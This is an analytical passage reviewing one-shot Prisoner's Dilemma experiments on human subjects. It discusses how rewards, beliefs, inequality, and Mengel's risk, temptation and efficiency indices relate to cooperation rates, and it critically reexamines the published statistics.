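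### How much of the effect remains after controlling for beliefs

A higher reward may increase cooperation partly by making people more optimistic that others will cooperate. To estimate the rest of the reward's effect, Charness and colleagues compared students who faced different rewards but had made the same guess. They included only the 308 students who reported a score on the SAT, the American university entrance test, and controlled for that score, sex and age.

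In their linear regression, an extra dollar is associated with 3 points more cooperation when beliefs are held constant, and a guess one point higher is associated with 0.9 points more. An extra dollar raised these students' guesses by 7.6 points, so the part of the effect associated with beliefs is 0.9 × 7.6, or about 7 points. The total effect in this group is therefore about 10 points per dollar, of which roughly 30% remains after controlling for beliefs.

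A logistic regression gives a similar remaining effect of 3.8 points. Charness and colleagues call the remaining effect significant, but both estimates have a standard error of 2.2 points. On a two-tailed test, the logistic estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and the linear estimate is not significant even at that level, although it has an asterisk beside it. The data are consistent with a remaining effect of zero and with one of 7 points or more.

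These figures do not show that beliefs cause 70% of the effect. If students had looked only at the payoffs when choosing, and afterwards guessed that most people had chosen as they did, their guesses would still predict their choices very well, and controlling for those guesses would remove much of the reward's effect. Trusting people might also be both more optimistic and more cooperative, without either trait causing the other. Charness and colleagues say that they are reporting correlations, and they think beliefs and actions probably affect each other.

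The non-players' guesses allow a rough correction. They rose by 5.2 points per dollar in a comparable regression, compared with 7.6 for the players' guesses. If 5.2 is closer to how much the reward raised players' expectations before they chose, beliefs would account for less than 5 of the 10 points. The true figure could be even lower, because self-similarity probably inflates the 0.9 as well.

Other experiments give better evidence that beliefs can change choices. Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, varied how much money second players sent back to isolate the effect of first players' beliefs on their choices, and found a significant causal effect. But a selfish player in a trust game has reason to send money if they expect enough in return, whereas a selfish player in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma should defect whatever they expect the other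 player to do.

*The role of game riskiness on the expectation-cooperation link in social dilemmas* reports three studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma, including one in which the experimenters manipulated what players expected. Expectations had a larger effect on cooperation when the gap between a cooperator's two possible payoffs was larger relative to the gap between a defector's. In the four games here, the cooperator's gap grows from 2 dollars at R = 3 to 5 dollars at R = 6, while the defector's is always 5 dollars. Beliefs may therefore matter more at higher rewards, but a regression that estimates a single effect of beliefs would not show any such difference.

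Charness and colleagues also found that, among students who expected the same level of cooperation from others, cooperation rose by 2.7 points for every 100 additional SAT points. But students with higher scores expected less cooperation. Without the control for expectations, the difference shrinks to about 1.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero with this sample. The result therefore does not clearly contradict *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, which found that people with high reasoning ability cooperated less in their first one-shot game.

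### Repeated games with similar K

Charness and colleagues suspected that people might bring habits from repeated games into a one-shot game, so they compared their results with those of an earlier repeated-game experiment. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 New York University undergraduates play between 23 and 77 repeated games each. The payoffs in points were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R at 32, 40 or 48. After each round, the chance of another round (δ) was one half for some groups and three quarters for others.

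| K | One-shot game | Repeated, all rounds, δ = ½ | Repeated, all rounds, δ = ¾ | First round of first game, δ = ½ | First round of first game, δ = ¾ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 23% | | | | |
| 0.18 | | 10% | 20% | 34% | 34% |
| 0.33 | 34% | | | | |
| 0.39 | | 18% | 59% | 54% | 37% |
| 0.50 | 51% | | | | |
| 0.61 | | 35% | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.67 | 60% | | | | |

Charness and colleagues averaged the all-rounds cooperation rates across the two values of δ, which gives 15%, 38% and 56%. These three averages and the four one-shot rates lie almost on a straight line when plotted against K, and the line accounts for about 96% of their variation. The researchers conclude that K predicts cooperation well in both kinds of game.

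The fit depends heavily on averaging cooperation rates across the two values of δ, the chance of another round. The average rate doesn't come from any game that was actually played, and it would have been different with two other values of δ. At K = 0.61, cooperation was 35% or 76% depending on δ, so K alone predicts behaviour in repeated games poorly. Charness and colleagues consider δ = ¾ more realistic than δ = ½, but with only the δ = ¾ groups, the line explains 77% of the variation.

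The figures for all rounds also come mostly from people who had already played many games. The first round of the first game is a closer match for students who play only once, although those players knew more rounds might follow. Cooperation in that round also rises with R, from 34% to 57%, but less steeply than in the one-shot experiment. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that the reward had an important effect on experienced players but not on inexperienced ones. However, they had an average of only 44 students for each combination of R and δ, about half as many as Charness and colleagues had at each reward, so they were less likely to detect an effect among beginners.

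Experience may also change the level of cooperation. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data for games with R = 32 and δ = ½, first-round cooperation fell from 29% in games that began within the first ten rounds of play to under 6% in those that began after more than a hundred rounds. Selfish players cannot sustain cooperation in equilibrium in these games, which have nearly the same K as the one-shot game with R = 3. The players in that one-shot game were playing for the first time, and their 23% cooperation rate might not have lasted if they had kept playing new partners and seeing the results.

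### More efficiency and less temptation

Charness and colleagues' design cannot support a claim as specific as their title, *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, because raising R alone both increases efficiency and reduces temptation. T and P never change, so the gain from mutual cooperation, R − P, and the gain from defecting on a cooperator, T − R, always add up to 5 dollars. Any linear formula that predicts cooperation from one of these gains therefore predicts it equally well from the other, however large the sample.

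Mengel's indices, as Gächter and colleagues define them, show the same problem in proportional terms. Over the four games, EFF, the efficiency gain (R−P)/R, rises from 33% to 50%, 60% and 67%, while TEMPT, the temptation (T−R)/T, falls from 57% to 43%, 29% and 14%. Only RISK, (P−S)/P, is constant, at 50%.

Cooperating cost less as the temptation to defect fell. At the cooperation rates observed, a student who cooperated earned $1.70 less on average than one who defected when R = 3, and exactly $1 less when R = 6. Students who cared about others as well as their own earnings had two reasons to cooperate more at R = 6, because cooperating cost them less and, if the partner also cooperated, benefited the partner more.

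An extra game with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1 would have helped to separate the effect of the reward from that of temptation. Its reward for mutual cooperation is the same as in the group where 23% cooperated, but defecting on a cooperator gains 1 dollar instead of 4. If cooperation had stayed near 23% in that game, the low reward would be the more likely reason for the low rate, and if it had risen towards 60%, temptation would be. Gächter and colleagues later varied efficiency and temptation separately across eight games.

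## Unequal rewards for mutual cooperation

Charness and colleagues paid both players equally for mutual cooperation in each of their four games. Equal payoffs kept the game simple and gave them twice as many comparable choices. They expected the same principles to hold in games with unequal payoffs, "although fairness concerns could then enter the picture".

Fairness may also have mattered in the games with equal rewards. When R rises from $3 to $6, two cooperators earn more in total, the lower of their two earnings rises, and they still earn the same as each other. The increase in cooperation from 23% to 60% could reflect concern for the total, the lower earnings, or equality. Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, separated these motives by giving two cooperators different rewards.

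### Three motives, one changed payoff

A player with an efficiency motive wants the pair to earn as much as possible in total. An egalitarian player wants a small gap between the two players' earnings. A Rawlsian player, named after the philosopher John Rawls, wants the lower of the two earnings to be as high as possible.

Schneider and Shields kept T at $7, P at $2 and S at $1, as in the 2016 experiment. In their unequal game, the row player's payoff comes first:

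| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 6 | 1, 7 |
| **Defect** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

The equal version has 4, 4 in the top-left cell, and the unequal version has 4, 6. The row player's payoffs are 7, 4, 2 and 1 in both versions, so the gain from defecting doesn't change. Raising the partner's reward from 4 to 6 increases the total from 8 to 10, which makes mutual cooperation more attractive to a player who cares about efficiency. It also opens a gap of 2 between the players, which makes mutual cooperation less attractive to an egalitarian. The lower payoff is still 4, so its appeal to a Rawlsian doesn't change.

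To make the predictions exact, let a be a player's own payoff, b the partner's, and w a weight between 0 and 1. The three motives value an outcome at

- efficiency: a + w·b
- equality: (1 − w)a − w|a − b|
- worse-off player: (1 − w)a + w·min(a, b)

Schneider and Shields use the same formula for efficiency as for altruism, but apply it only when the player expects the partner to cooperate. A player who expects defection considers only their own payoff.

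If the partner cooperates in the unequal game, an egalitarian row player values defecting at 7(1 − w) − 6w and cooperating at 4(1 − w) − 2w, so cooperating is better once w exceeds 3/7. The table gives the cut-off for each pair of rewards. A lower cut-off means more people should cooperate.

| Own reward, partner's reward | Efficiency | Equality | Worse-off player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | never | 0.40 | 0.67 |
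| 4, 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 4, 6 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 6, 4 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 6, 6 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

In the equal games, a higher reward either raises the likelihood of cooperation or leaves it unchanged under every motive, so the 2016 results could not distinguish between the motives.

### What 150 students chose

The participants were 150 undergraduates at a private university in California. In unequal games, half always had the lower reward and half always had the higher one. They played four games in which the two players' rewards for mutual cooperation were 3 and 3, 4 and 4, 4 and 6, or 6 and 6. They also played two games with all payoffs multiplied by five, in which these rewards were 20 and 20 or 20 and 30.

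Unlike the students in 2016, who each made one choice, participants saw all six payoff tables on one screen and chose in each without knowing the partner's choice. They then chose again as first mover, and as second mover in response to each possible choice by the partner. They learned no results until the end, and the experimenters paid them for one game drawn at random, so each simultaneous choice had a one-in-twelve chance of determining their pay. They earned $22.44 on average, including $7 for taking part.

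| Own reward, partner's reward | Group | Simultaneous | Moving first | After partner cooperates | Guess about partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | Lower | 31% | 39% | 33% | 52% |
| 3, 3 | Higher | 27% | 29% | 27% | 53% |
| 4, 4 | Lower | 37% | 45% | 37% | 51% |
| 4, 4 | Higher | 35% | 45% | 40% | 58% |
| 4, 6 | Lower | 24% | 37% | 35% | 48% |
| 6, 4 | Higher | 36% | 37% | 57% | 52% |
| 6, 6 | Lower | 49% | 49% | 57% | 50% |
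| 6, 6 | Higher | 51% | 55% | 57% | 60% |

The equal games reproduce the 2016 pattern, though the increase is less steep. Across both groups, simultaneous cooperation rose from 29% at R = 3 to 36% at R = 4 and 50% at R = 6. The increase is significant within each group (p < 0.01).

When the partner's reward rose from $4 to $6, cooperation in the lower-reward group fell from 37% to 24%. The fall was significant in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's two choices (Z = 2.67, p < 0.01). For yes-or-no choices, Z depends only on how many people switched in each direction, and this value implies that 12 people cooperated only in the equal game and 2 only in the unequal one. Of the three motives, only equality predicts this fall.

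The higher-reward group also cooperated less when the partner's reward fell from $6 to $4 and their own stayed at $6. Cooperation dropped from 51% to 36% (p = 0.012), and the test statistic implies that 15 people switched to defecting and 4 switched to cooperating. All three motives predict this drop, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The same group cooperated about equally at 4, 4 and 6, 4, although the second game paid them $2 more for mutual cooperation. Schneider and Shields treat this as evidence against efficiency and Rawlsian concern. They leave the prediction for egalitarians open, because the extra money comes with inequality. By their formula, an egalitarian is more willing to cooperate at 6, 4 than at 4, 4 only if he or she thinks the partner is more than 70% likely to cooperate, and the average guess was well below that.

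Support is weaker in the scaled-up games, where the lower-reward group's cooperation rate was 31% with equal rewards and 28% with unequal ones, a difference that is not significant. Overall cooperation changed little with the larger stakes. At 20, 20 it was 30% across both groups, compared with 36% in the same game at a fifth of the stakes.

Schneider and Shields conclude that inequality, rather than total payoff, is the main driver of cooperation in the simultaneous game. Calling inequality the main driver is too strong, because raising the reward from 4, 4 to 6, 6 increased cooperation by 14 percentage points even though cooperators received equal payoffs in both games. The equality formula can explain this increase, since a player at 6, 6 gives up only $1 to avoid the unequal 7–1 split, but the other two formulas can explain it too.

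### When the partner has already cooperated

Inequality may affect cooperation because people dislike it, or because it makes them doubt that their partner will cooperate. Second movers who know that their partner has cooperated have no such doubt, and inequality had almost no effect on them. In the lower-reward group, 28 of 75 cooperated when both players' reward was 4, and 26 did when the partner's was 6. In the simultaneous games, the numbers were 28 and 18. In the higher-reward group, 43 second movers cooperated when both players' reward was 6, and 43 did when the partner's was 4.

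These second movers responded mostly to what cooperation cost them. Between 27% and 33% returned cooperation when it cost $4, between 35% and 40% when it cost $3, and 57% in all three cases when it cost $1. The partner's reward made little difference. This counts against the efficiency motive, which predicts more cooperation at 4, 6 than at 4, 4 even when the partner's choice is known.

The three-point fall in the cooperation rate is a weaker problem for the equality motive. In the distribution of weights that Schneider and Shields fitted to their data, about a tenth of people lie between the cut-offs for 4, 4 and 4, 6, so the rate should have fallen by roughly ten points. With 75 people, chance could account for the difference. The equality motive also predicts a bigger effect when players are unsure whether their partner will cooperate. For a player who puts the chance at 70%, the cut-offs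 are 0.50 and 0.71, about twice as far apart as when the partner is certain to cooperate.

In the 6, 6 game, 57% of second movers cooperated after their partner had cooperated, and 4% after their partner had defected. Pure altruism predicts equal rates. People who return kindness would cooperate less with defectors, and so would egalitarian and Rawlsian players, because cooperating with a defector changes the payoffs from 2, 2 to 1, 7.

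Magical thinking also fits the results poorly. It predicts less cooperation once the partner's choice is known, but second movers whose partner had cooperated were at least as likely to cooperate as simultaneous players in every game, and more likely overall (p < 0.01).

### Could beliefs explain the fall?

After the simultaneous games, participants guessed how many people in the other group had cooperated, and earned $5 if they were exactly right. The lower-reward group guessed 50.7% on average when both groups' reward was 4, and 47.9% when the other group's reward was 6 (p = 0.058). If cooperation rises by 0.9 percentage points for each extra point expected, as it did in 2016, the lower guess would explain about 2.5 of the 13 points by which this group's cooperation fell.

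Beliefs could explain much more of the fall in cooperation in the higher-reward group. Their guess fell from 59.8% at 6, 6 to 51.8% at 6, 4, enough to account for about half of their 15-point drop in cooperation. They had good reason to be less optimistic, since their partner now gained $3 instead of $1 by defecting on a cooperator. The lower-reward group's partners had less to gain from defecting at 4, 6 than at 4, 4, so that group's fall in cooperation is better evidence for a dislike of inequality.

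The guesses, made after people chose, may not accurately reflect what they believed when choosing. The lower-reward group guessed about 50% in all three equal games, while their partners' actual cooperation rose from 27% to 51%. If some people acted on doubts that their guesses did not capture, beliefs could explain more of the fall in cooperation than the calculation suggests. The second movers' indifference to inequality is some evidence for this.

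The first movers' choices complicate this explanation. Those in the lower-reward group cooperated less often at 4, 6 than at 4, 4 (37% against 45%), although their partners returned cooperation more often at 4, 6 (57% against 40%). Given how second movers behaved at 4, 6, cooperating earned first movers $2.72 on average and defecting earned $2.33. These first movers either disliked ending up behind or did not realise how little their partners would gain by defecting.

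The presentation may also have made inequality more noticeable. All six tables appeared together, and the instructions used unequal games for the worked example and the practice questions. A person who saw only one table might pay less attention to the inequality.

### Equality or the worse-off player

Schneider and Shields also fitted a model of each motive to the 2,700 simultaneous and second-mover choices, allowing for errors and for weights that differ between people. They measured fit by log-likelihood, which is closer to zero when a model fits better. A model that gave each option a 50% chance would score about −1,871.

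| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Selfish | −1,694 |
| Efficiency | −1,399 |
| Worse-off player | −1,121 |
| Equality | −1,102 |
| Mixture of all four | −973 |
| Mixture without efficiency | −974 |
| Mixture without the worse-off player | −1,024 |
| Mixture without equality | −1,027 |

Of the single motives, equality fits people's choices best, but only slightly. It gives them an average probability of 66.5%, compared with 66.0% for concern for the worse-off player. In the full mixture model, 34% of people are Rawlsian (concerned for the worse-off player), 32% egalitarian, 19% selfish and 16% motivated by efficiency (the total payoff). Removing either of the two largest groups makes the fit much worse, while removing the efficiency group hardly changes it. The experiment therefore gives good evidence against total payoff as the main motive, but only modest evidence for equality over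 concern for the worse-off.

The efficiency motive fits poorly partly because of the games with low rewards. When mutual cooperation pays each player 3, this motive never favours returning cooperation, yet 30% of second movers returned it.

Participants also made 15 choices about dividing money with a stranger. Those who chose more generously cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma games (a correlation of 0.49), so confusion about the payoffs does not fully explain cooperation.

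### Other experiments with unequal payoffs

An earlier experiment, *Asymmetric Payoffs in Simultaneous and Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2006), also found that unequal payoffs reduced cooperation when players chose simultaneously. When they moved in turn, cooperation was highest if the disadvantaged player went first. Similarly, Schneider and Shields's figures for the 4, 6 game imply that both players would cooperate about 21% of the time if the lower-paid player went first and 13% if the higher-paid player did.

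*Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality* (Bland, Bochet and colleagues, 2023), a larger and later test, found no effect of inequality. In it, 770 students played games in which two cooperators earned 9, 9 or 9, 6 or 6, 6, with T at 10, P at 3 and S at 0. Each student played only one version, with a series of partners. In the version closest to a one-shot game, with a 10% chance of another round, cooperation was 40% at 9, 9 but only 12% at 9, 6 and 11% at 6, 6. The last two rates do not differ significantly (p = 0.89). A concern for efficiency would be expected to make cooperation more common at 9, 6 than at 6, 6, and a strong dislike of inequality to make it less common.

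This conflicts less with the 2022 results than it seems to. Averaged over both groups, Schneider and Shields's simultaneous cooperation fell only from 36% with rewards of 4, 4 to 30% with rewards of 4, 6. A drop of the same proportion from 11% would be hard to detect. In both experiments, a better reward for one player did not make that player more cooperative. When Bland and colleagues raised the chance of another round to 80%, they estimated that 28% of the higher-paid players in the unequal game used strategies that begin with cooperation, compared with 32% of the lower-paid. The higher-paid players may have been reluctant to cooperate because they expected the lower-paid to defect.

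Bland and colleagues also used separate bargaining and giving games to measure how much each student disliked earning less than the other player and how much they disliked earning more. Dislike of earning less did not predict cooperation, even among the lower-paid players in the unequal game, where it should have mattered most. Dislike of earning more did predict cooperation in the near one-shot games.

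A recent trust game suggests that inequality does reduce cooperation. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) doubled the first player's starting money, and the proportion of second players who shared fell from 44% to 20%. First players also trusted less, and beliefs fell by a similar amount.

People may also favour whichever principle benefits them. In *Equality and efficiency shape cooperation in multiple-public-goods provision problems*, participants who gained most from an unequal but efficient public good contributed more to it, while those who gained least preferred the good with equal returns. Schneider and Shields found a similar split between higher-paid and lower-paid players.

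The type of participant could matter too. *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004) found that efficiency, concern for the worst-off and selfishness explained most choices about dividing money, while leading theories of inequality aversion missed important patterns. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2004), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, replied that this result depended heavily on the participants, who were economics and business students.

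## Experiments with many games and the pooled data

Raising R alone makes mutual cooperation more efficient and also reduces the temptation to defect, so it cannot show which of these changes people respond to. Changing T, P or S as well can help to separate them, and several teams have had the same people play a series of such games. Mengel's three indices, for temptation, risk and the efficiency gain from cooperation, make it easier to see what each change does:

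| Index | Formula | In the μ game | μ = 1 | μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPT | (T−R)/T | 1/(2+μ) | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| RISK | (P−S)/P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EFF | (R−P)/R | μ/(1+μ) | 0.50 | 0.80 |

RISK is 1 at every μ because a player who cooperates with a defector gets nothing. Raising μ therefore lowers TEMPT and raises EFF, just as raising R alone does.

As Gächter and colleagues note, multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the indices unchanged, but adding a constant changes them. Adding a dollar to every payoff at μ = 4 gives Charness and colleagues' game with R = 6, and RISK falls from 1 to 0.5. This matters little when one team runs all the games, but it is a problem when comparing games from different laboratories.

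### Greed and fear

Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation in PD Games*, used four one-shot games. They combined a high or low T with a high or low S and kept R and P fixed. T affects only TEMPT and S affects only RISK, so EFF was the same in all four games. Ahn and colleagues described the payoffs with two other indices, which divide the gains from defecting by the whole payoff range:

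greed = (T−R)/(T−S)

fear = (P−S)/(T−S)

Both helped predict cooperation, and according to Gächter and colleagues, greed had the larger effect. People therefore respond to payoffs even when the efficiency gain is constant.

Rapoport's K-index gives greed and fear equal weight, because K, greed and fear always add up to 1. For example, the payoffs 9, 6, 2 and 1 and the payoffs 9, 8, 4 and 1 both have a K of 0.5, but greed is three times fear in the first game and a third of fear in the second. Ahn and colleagues' result implies more cooperation in the second game, which has less greed.

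Schmidt and colleagues (2001), in *Dilemma games*, did the reverse, varying R and P across six games while keeping T and S fixed. In their data greed and fear had similar effects, as K would predict. But with T and S fixed, greed rises only when R falls and fear rises only when P rises, and both changes also make mutual cooperation less efficient. People who cared only about efficiency could therefore have produced the same result.

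These two experiments may be compatible. If people respond to temptation and efficiency but hardly to risk, greed should matter more than fear when only T and S change. When R and P change, fear should also appear important because people are responding to efficiency. This explanation fits both results, but neither experiment could test it directly.

The indices can also be misleading. Suppose T rises from 7 to 9 while R, P and S stay at 6, 2 and 1. Cooperating with a defector still costs one dollar, but fear falls from 0.17 to 0.13 because the payoff range, from worst to best, is wider. Similarly, in the μ game, fear falls from one third at μ = 1 to one sixth at μ = 4 while RISK doesn't change. Whether a higher μ makes cooperation less risky depends on whether people compare the possible loss with P or with the payoff range.

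### Eleven punishments

Engel and Zhurakhovska (2012), in *When is the Risk of Cooperation Worth Taking*, changed only P, the payoff for mutual defection. Each participant played eleven games without learning any results in between. Cooperation fell as P rose.

Like Charness and colleagues' experiment, this one changed two incentives at once. If P rises from 2 to 3 in the game with payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 1, RISK rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and EFF falls from 0.67 to 0.5. TEMPT stays the same, so temptation cannot explain the fall in cooperation. Efficiency is the only one of Mengel's three incentives that changed in both experiments, so it is the simplest explanation for both results. But people could also have responded to temptation when R changed and to risk when P changed.

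Engel and Zhurakhovska also gave the same people separate tests of their motives. They explained cooperation by the gains from cooperating, expectations about others, risk aversion, loss aversion and inequity aversion. Each of the five was significant only when the analysis controlled for the other four. They suggest that this is why earlier attempts to link personality with cooperation failed. Motives with opposite effects can mask each other, but a result that appears only with a full set of controls depends heavily on choosing the right ones.

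A person's attitude to risk may even change the direction of the response. Gächter and colleagues describe experiments by Au and colleagues (2012) and Ng and Au (2016), in which people played between 16 and 28 games without feedback. The experimenters measured the riskiness of cooperating by comparing the spread of a cooperator's two possible payoffs with the spread of a defector's:

riskiness = (R−S) / [(R−S) + (T−P)]

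Risk-averse people cooperated more in the less risky games, and risk-seeking people in the riskier ones. In the μ game both spreads are 1+μ, so riskiness is one half at every μ and cannot explain any effect of the bonus. When Charness and colleagues raised R from $3 to $6, riskiness rose from 0.29 to 0.50, which should have discouraged risk-averse students. Cooperation rose anyway, so if risk aversion did reduce cooperation, something else outweighed it.

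### How the other games in a session change the answer

Participants in the experiments by Ahn, Schmidt and their colleagues learned the result of each game before playing the next, so earlier games could affect later choices. Before the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ahn and colleagues had people play coordination games, in which two players do best by settling on the same outcome. Those who had reached the outcome that was best for both cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, especially if they had played the coordination games with the same partner throughout.

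Experience can also lower cooperation. *Generating Distrust in PD Games* (Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues, 1999), a working paper from the same research group, reports low cooperation rates that declined further with repetition. Presenting the games in random order stops this decline from favouring one set of payoffs, but the measured effect of the payoffs is still an average over people with very different experiences.

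Vlaev and Chater (2006), in *Game Relativity*, studied this influence deliberately. They suspected that people judge how favourable a game is to cooperation much as they judge loudness or brightness, by comparing it with what they have recently encountered. Their games had nine values of K, from 0.1 to 0.9. T was always 20 and S was always 0, while R rose and P fell as K increased. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 20, 10, 8 and 0 at K = 0.1; 20, 14, 4 and 0 at K = 0.5; and 20, 19, 1 and 0 at K = 0.9. Some versions multiplied all four payoffs by 4, 7 or 10 to make repeated games harder to recognise.

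In each of three main experiments, 32 people recruited from Oxford's student population played 48 or 50 rounds for money. In each round, they played against a random, anonymous member of a group of eight. Before choosing, they estimated the chance that the other player would cooperate, and earned more for accurate estimates. After each round they saw what the other player had done.

The most informative comparisons involve the game with K = 0.5, which both halves of the sample played alongside different games.

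| Other values of K in the session | Cooperation at K = 0.5 | Predicted cooperation at K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.6 | 40% | 48% |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 16% | 21% |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 | 38% | 46% |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 | 12% | 22% |

People cooperated more in the game with K = 0.5 when it was one of the more favourable games in the session, by 24 percentage points in one experiment (p = 0.02) and 26 in the other (p = 0.001). These differences are about as large as the effect of doubling K in Charness and colleagues' experiment, where raising the reward from $4 to $6 increased cooperation by about 27 percentage points.

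Confusion is unlikely to be the reason. In a separate test, 56 people saw pairs of these games and had to pick the one in which others would cooperate more. They chose the game with the higher K in 85% of pairs even when the two values were only 0.1 apart.

Feedback could have enlarged the gap, since people who begin to cooperate encourage their partners to continue. The significance tests also treat the 16 people in each condition as independent, although they played in groups of eight and influenced each other. To deal with this, Vlaev and Chater repeated the experiments with imaginary partners, no feedback and no payment for choices. The gaps at K = 0.5 were even wider, at 80% against 28% and 75% against 35%. Judging by the reported tests, only 16 people took part in each version, so the size of the gaps is very uncertain. But there was still a contrast between games when people had no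 real partners.

Expectations do not seem to explain the contrast either. In the imaginary versions, people's own choices differed significantly between conditions, but their predictions about other people did not.

Feedback mattered more in the remaining experiment, in which everyone saw all nine values of K but in different proportions. Half the participants saw K = 0.1 sixteen times and K = 0.9 twice, and the other half saw the reverse. With feedback, average cooperation was 41% in the session where unfavourable games were common and 59% in the session where favourable games were common (p = 0.005). With imaginary partners and no feedback, the rates were 54% and 60%, and the difference was not significant. If people had only compared each game with the average, they should have cooperated less when favourable games were common. Vlaev and Chater think that players in that session met more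 cooperators, found that cooperating earned more than it did in the other session, and so kept cooperating.

A favourable game can lower cooperation in the next game, which looks worse by comparison, but it can also raise it, because the player is more likely to have just met someone who cooperated. Vlaev and Chater (2007), in *Context effects in games*, later varied the order of very favourable and very unfavourable games and again found a contrast effect from one trial to the next.

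How steeply cooperation rises with the reward depends on which rewards the experimenter includes. In the experiment with six values of K, cooperation rose from K = 0.1 to K = 0.5 in one session much as it rose from K = 0.5 to K = 0.9 in the other. Each session alone would give a quite different curve. People cooperated more at higher K in every version, but the cooperation rate at a particular K depends partly on the session.

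The problem may be smaller in short experiments. In Vlaev and Chater's data, the contrasts were in the expected direction after ten rounds, but most were not significant until the twentieth. Their instructions also told participants that the payoffs would change and that the researchers were interested in how people responded, which may have encouraged comparison. People who play only a few games, with no feedback and more neutral instructions, have less reason to make such comparisons.

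| Experiment | Payoffs changed | Mengel's indices affected | Feedback between games | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | T and S | TEMPT and RISK, separately | Yes | Greed reduced cooperation more than fear |
| Schmidt and colleagues | R and P | All three | Yes | Greed and fear had similar effects |
| Vlaev and Chater | R and P | TEMPT and EFF | Yes, except in imaginary play | Cooperation rose with K |
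| Engel and Zhurakhovska | P | RISK and EFF | No | Cooperation fell as P rose |

### Mengel's 73 games

Researchers have run far more Prisoner's Dilemma experiments than these, usually with a single set of payoffs chosen for some other purpose. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, used the differences between them, in a meta-study of 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Part of the analysis covers 73 games that people played either once or with randomly changing partners. Mengel regressed the average cooperation rate in each game on the three indices, which gave

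cooperation rate = 0.370 − 0.255 × RISK + 0.003 × TEMPT + 0.291 × EFF

Raising RISK from 0.5 to 1 is associated with a drop in cooperation of about 13 percentage points, and raising EFF by the same amount with an increase of about 15. Temptation has almost no effect after controlling for RISK and EFF, but Mengel found that it was the best predictor in finitely repeated games.

In an LSE blog post, Mengel concluded that people often fail to cooperate because they fear exploitation, and less because they are greedy. Policymakers who want more cooperation should therefore try to make cooperating safer before trying to make defecting less attractive.

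Mengel uses the British game show *Golden Balls* as one illustration. Two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Someone facing a stealer gets nothing either way, so splitting carries no risk, and contestants split surprisingly often. But the gain from mutual cooperation is also as large as it can be (EFF = 1), because two stealers get nothing. Efficiency could therefore explain the frequent splitting just as well as the lack of risk could.

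For the μ game, Mengel's equation gives 26% cooperation at μ = 1 and 35% at μ = 4. RISK does not change, so the rise comes from efficiency. The fitted rates in the multiplied-transfer experiment are much higher, with 45% giving everything at μ = 1 and 53% at μ = 4. But the two increases are almost the same, and both are far smaller than the jump from 0% to 75% in Capraro's formula. The equation is less reliable for absolute levels because adding a constant to every payoff changes its predictions. For example, adding one dollar to each payoff at μ = 4 raises the predicted rate from 35% to 44%.

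### What happens when the sample is restricted

Gächter and colleagues ran Mengel's regression again on narrower sets of games. In the table, standard errors are in parentheses.

| Games included | Number | RISK | TEMPT | EFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73 | −0.255 (0.061) | 0.003 (0.080) | 0.291 (0.089) |
| T > R > P > S | 66 | −0.142 (0.074) | 0.050 (0.084) | 0.360 (0.096) |
| T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S | 36 | −0.045 (0.123) | −0.492 (0.305) | 0.301 (0.149) |
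| T > R > P > S and 2R ≤ T + S | 30 | −0.178 (0.105) | −0.165 (0.179) | 0.443 (0.122) |

Seven of the 73 games are not strict Prisoner's Dilemmas. In some of them P equals S, so a player who expects defection loses nothing by cooperating. In two, S is higher than P, so a selfish player who expects defection should cooperate. Dropping these seven games cuts the estimated effect of risk almost in half, so a good part of Mengel's result came from them.

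Requiring 2R > T + S removes another 30 games. In games that fail this condition, such as Charness and colleagues' game with R = 3, mutual cooperation does not give the pair the highest total, so it is hard to call cooperation the socially better choice.

The condition also affects what RISK measures. Suppose S rises from $1 to $1.90 in the game with R = 3. RISK falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the total for a mixed pair rises from $8 to $8.90. EFF doesn't change, because it compares only mutual cooperation with mutual defection. If more people then cooperate, the regression attributes the whole increase to lower risk, although some of them may have wanted the higher total. Gächter and colleagues speculate that this may be why risk seems more important in games that fail the condition.

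In the 36 games that meet both conditions, neither risk nor temptation is significant, and efficiency is significant only at the 10% level. This doesn't rule out an effect of risk, because the standard error has doubled and the 95% confidence interval for RISK, about −0.30 to 0.21, still includes Mengel's original estimate. The difference between the risk coefficients in the 36 games and the 30 games could also easily be due to chance.

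The estimated effect of efficiency is almost the same in the 36 games (a coefficient of 0.30) and the full sample (0.29). Its significance weakened because the estimate became less precise. The coefficient is positive in all four rows.

The coefficient on temptation changes the most, from zero to −0.49, but its confidence interval is wide enough to include both no effect and an effect twice as large. Taken at face value, the equation for the 36 games predicts that cooperation rises 17 points between μ = 1 and μ = 4, with about half of the rise coming from lower temptation. Mengel's equation predicts a rise of 9 points, none of it from temptation.

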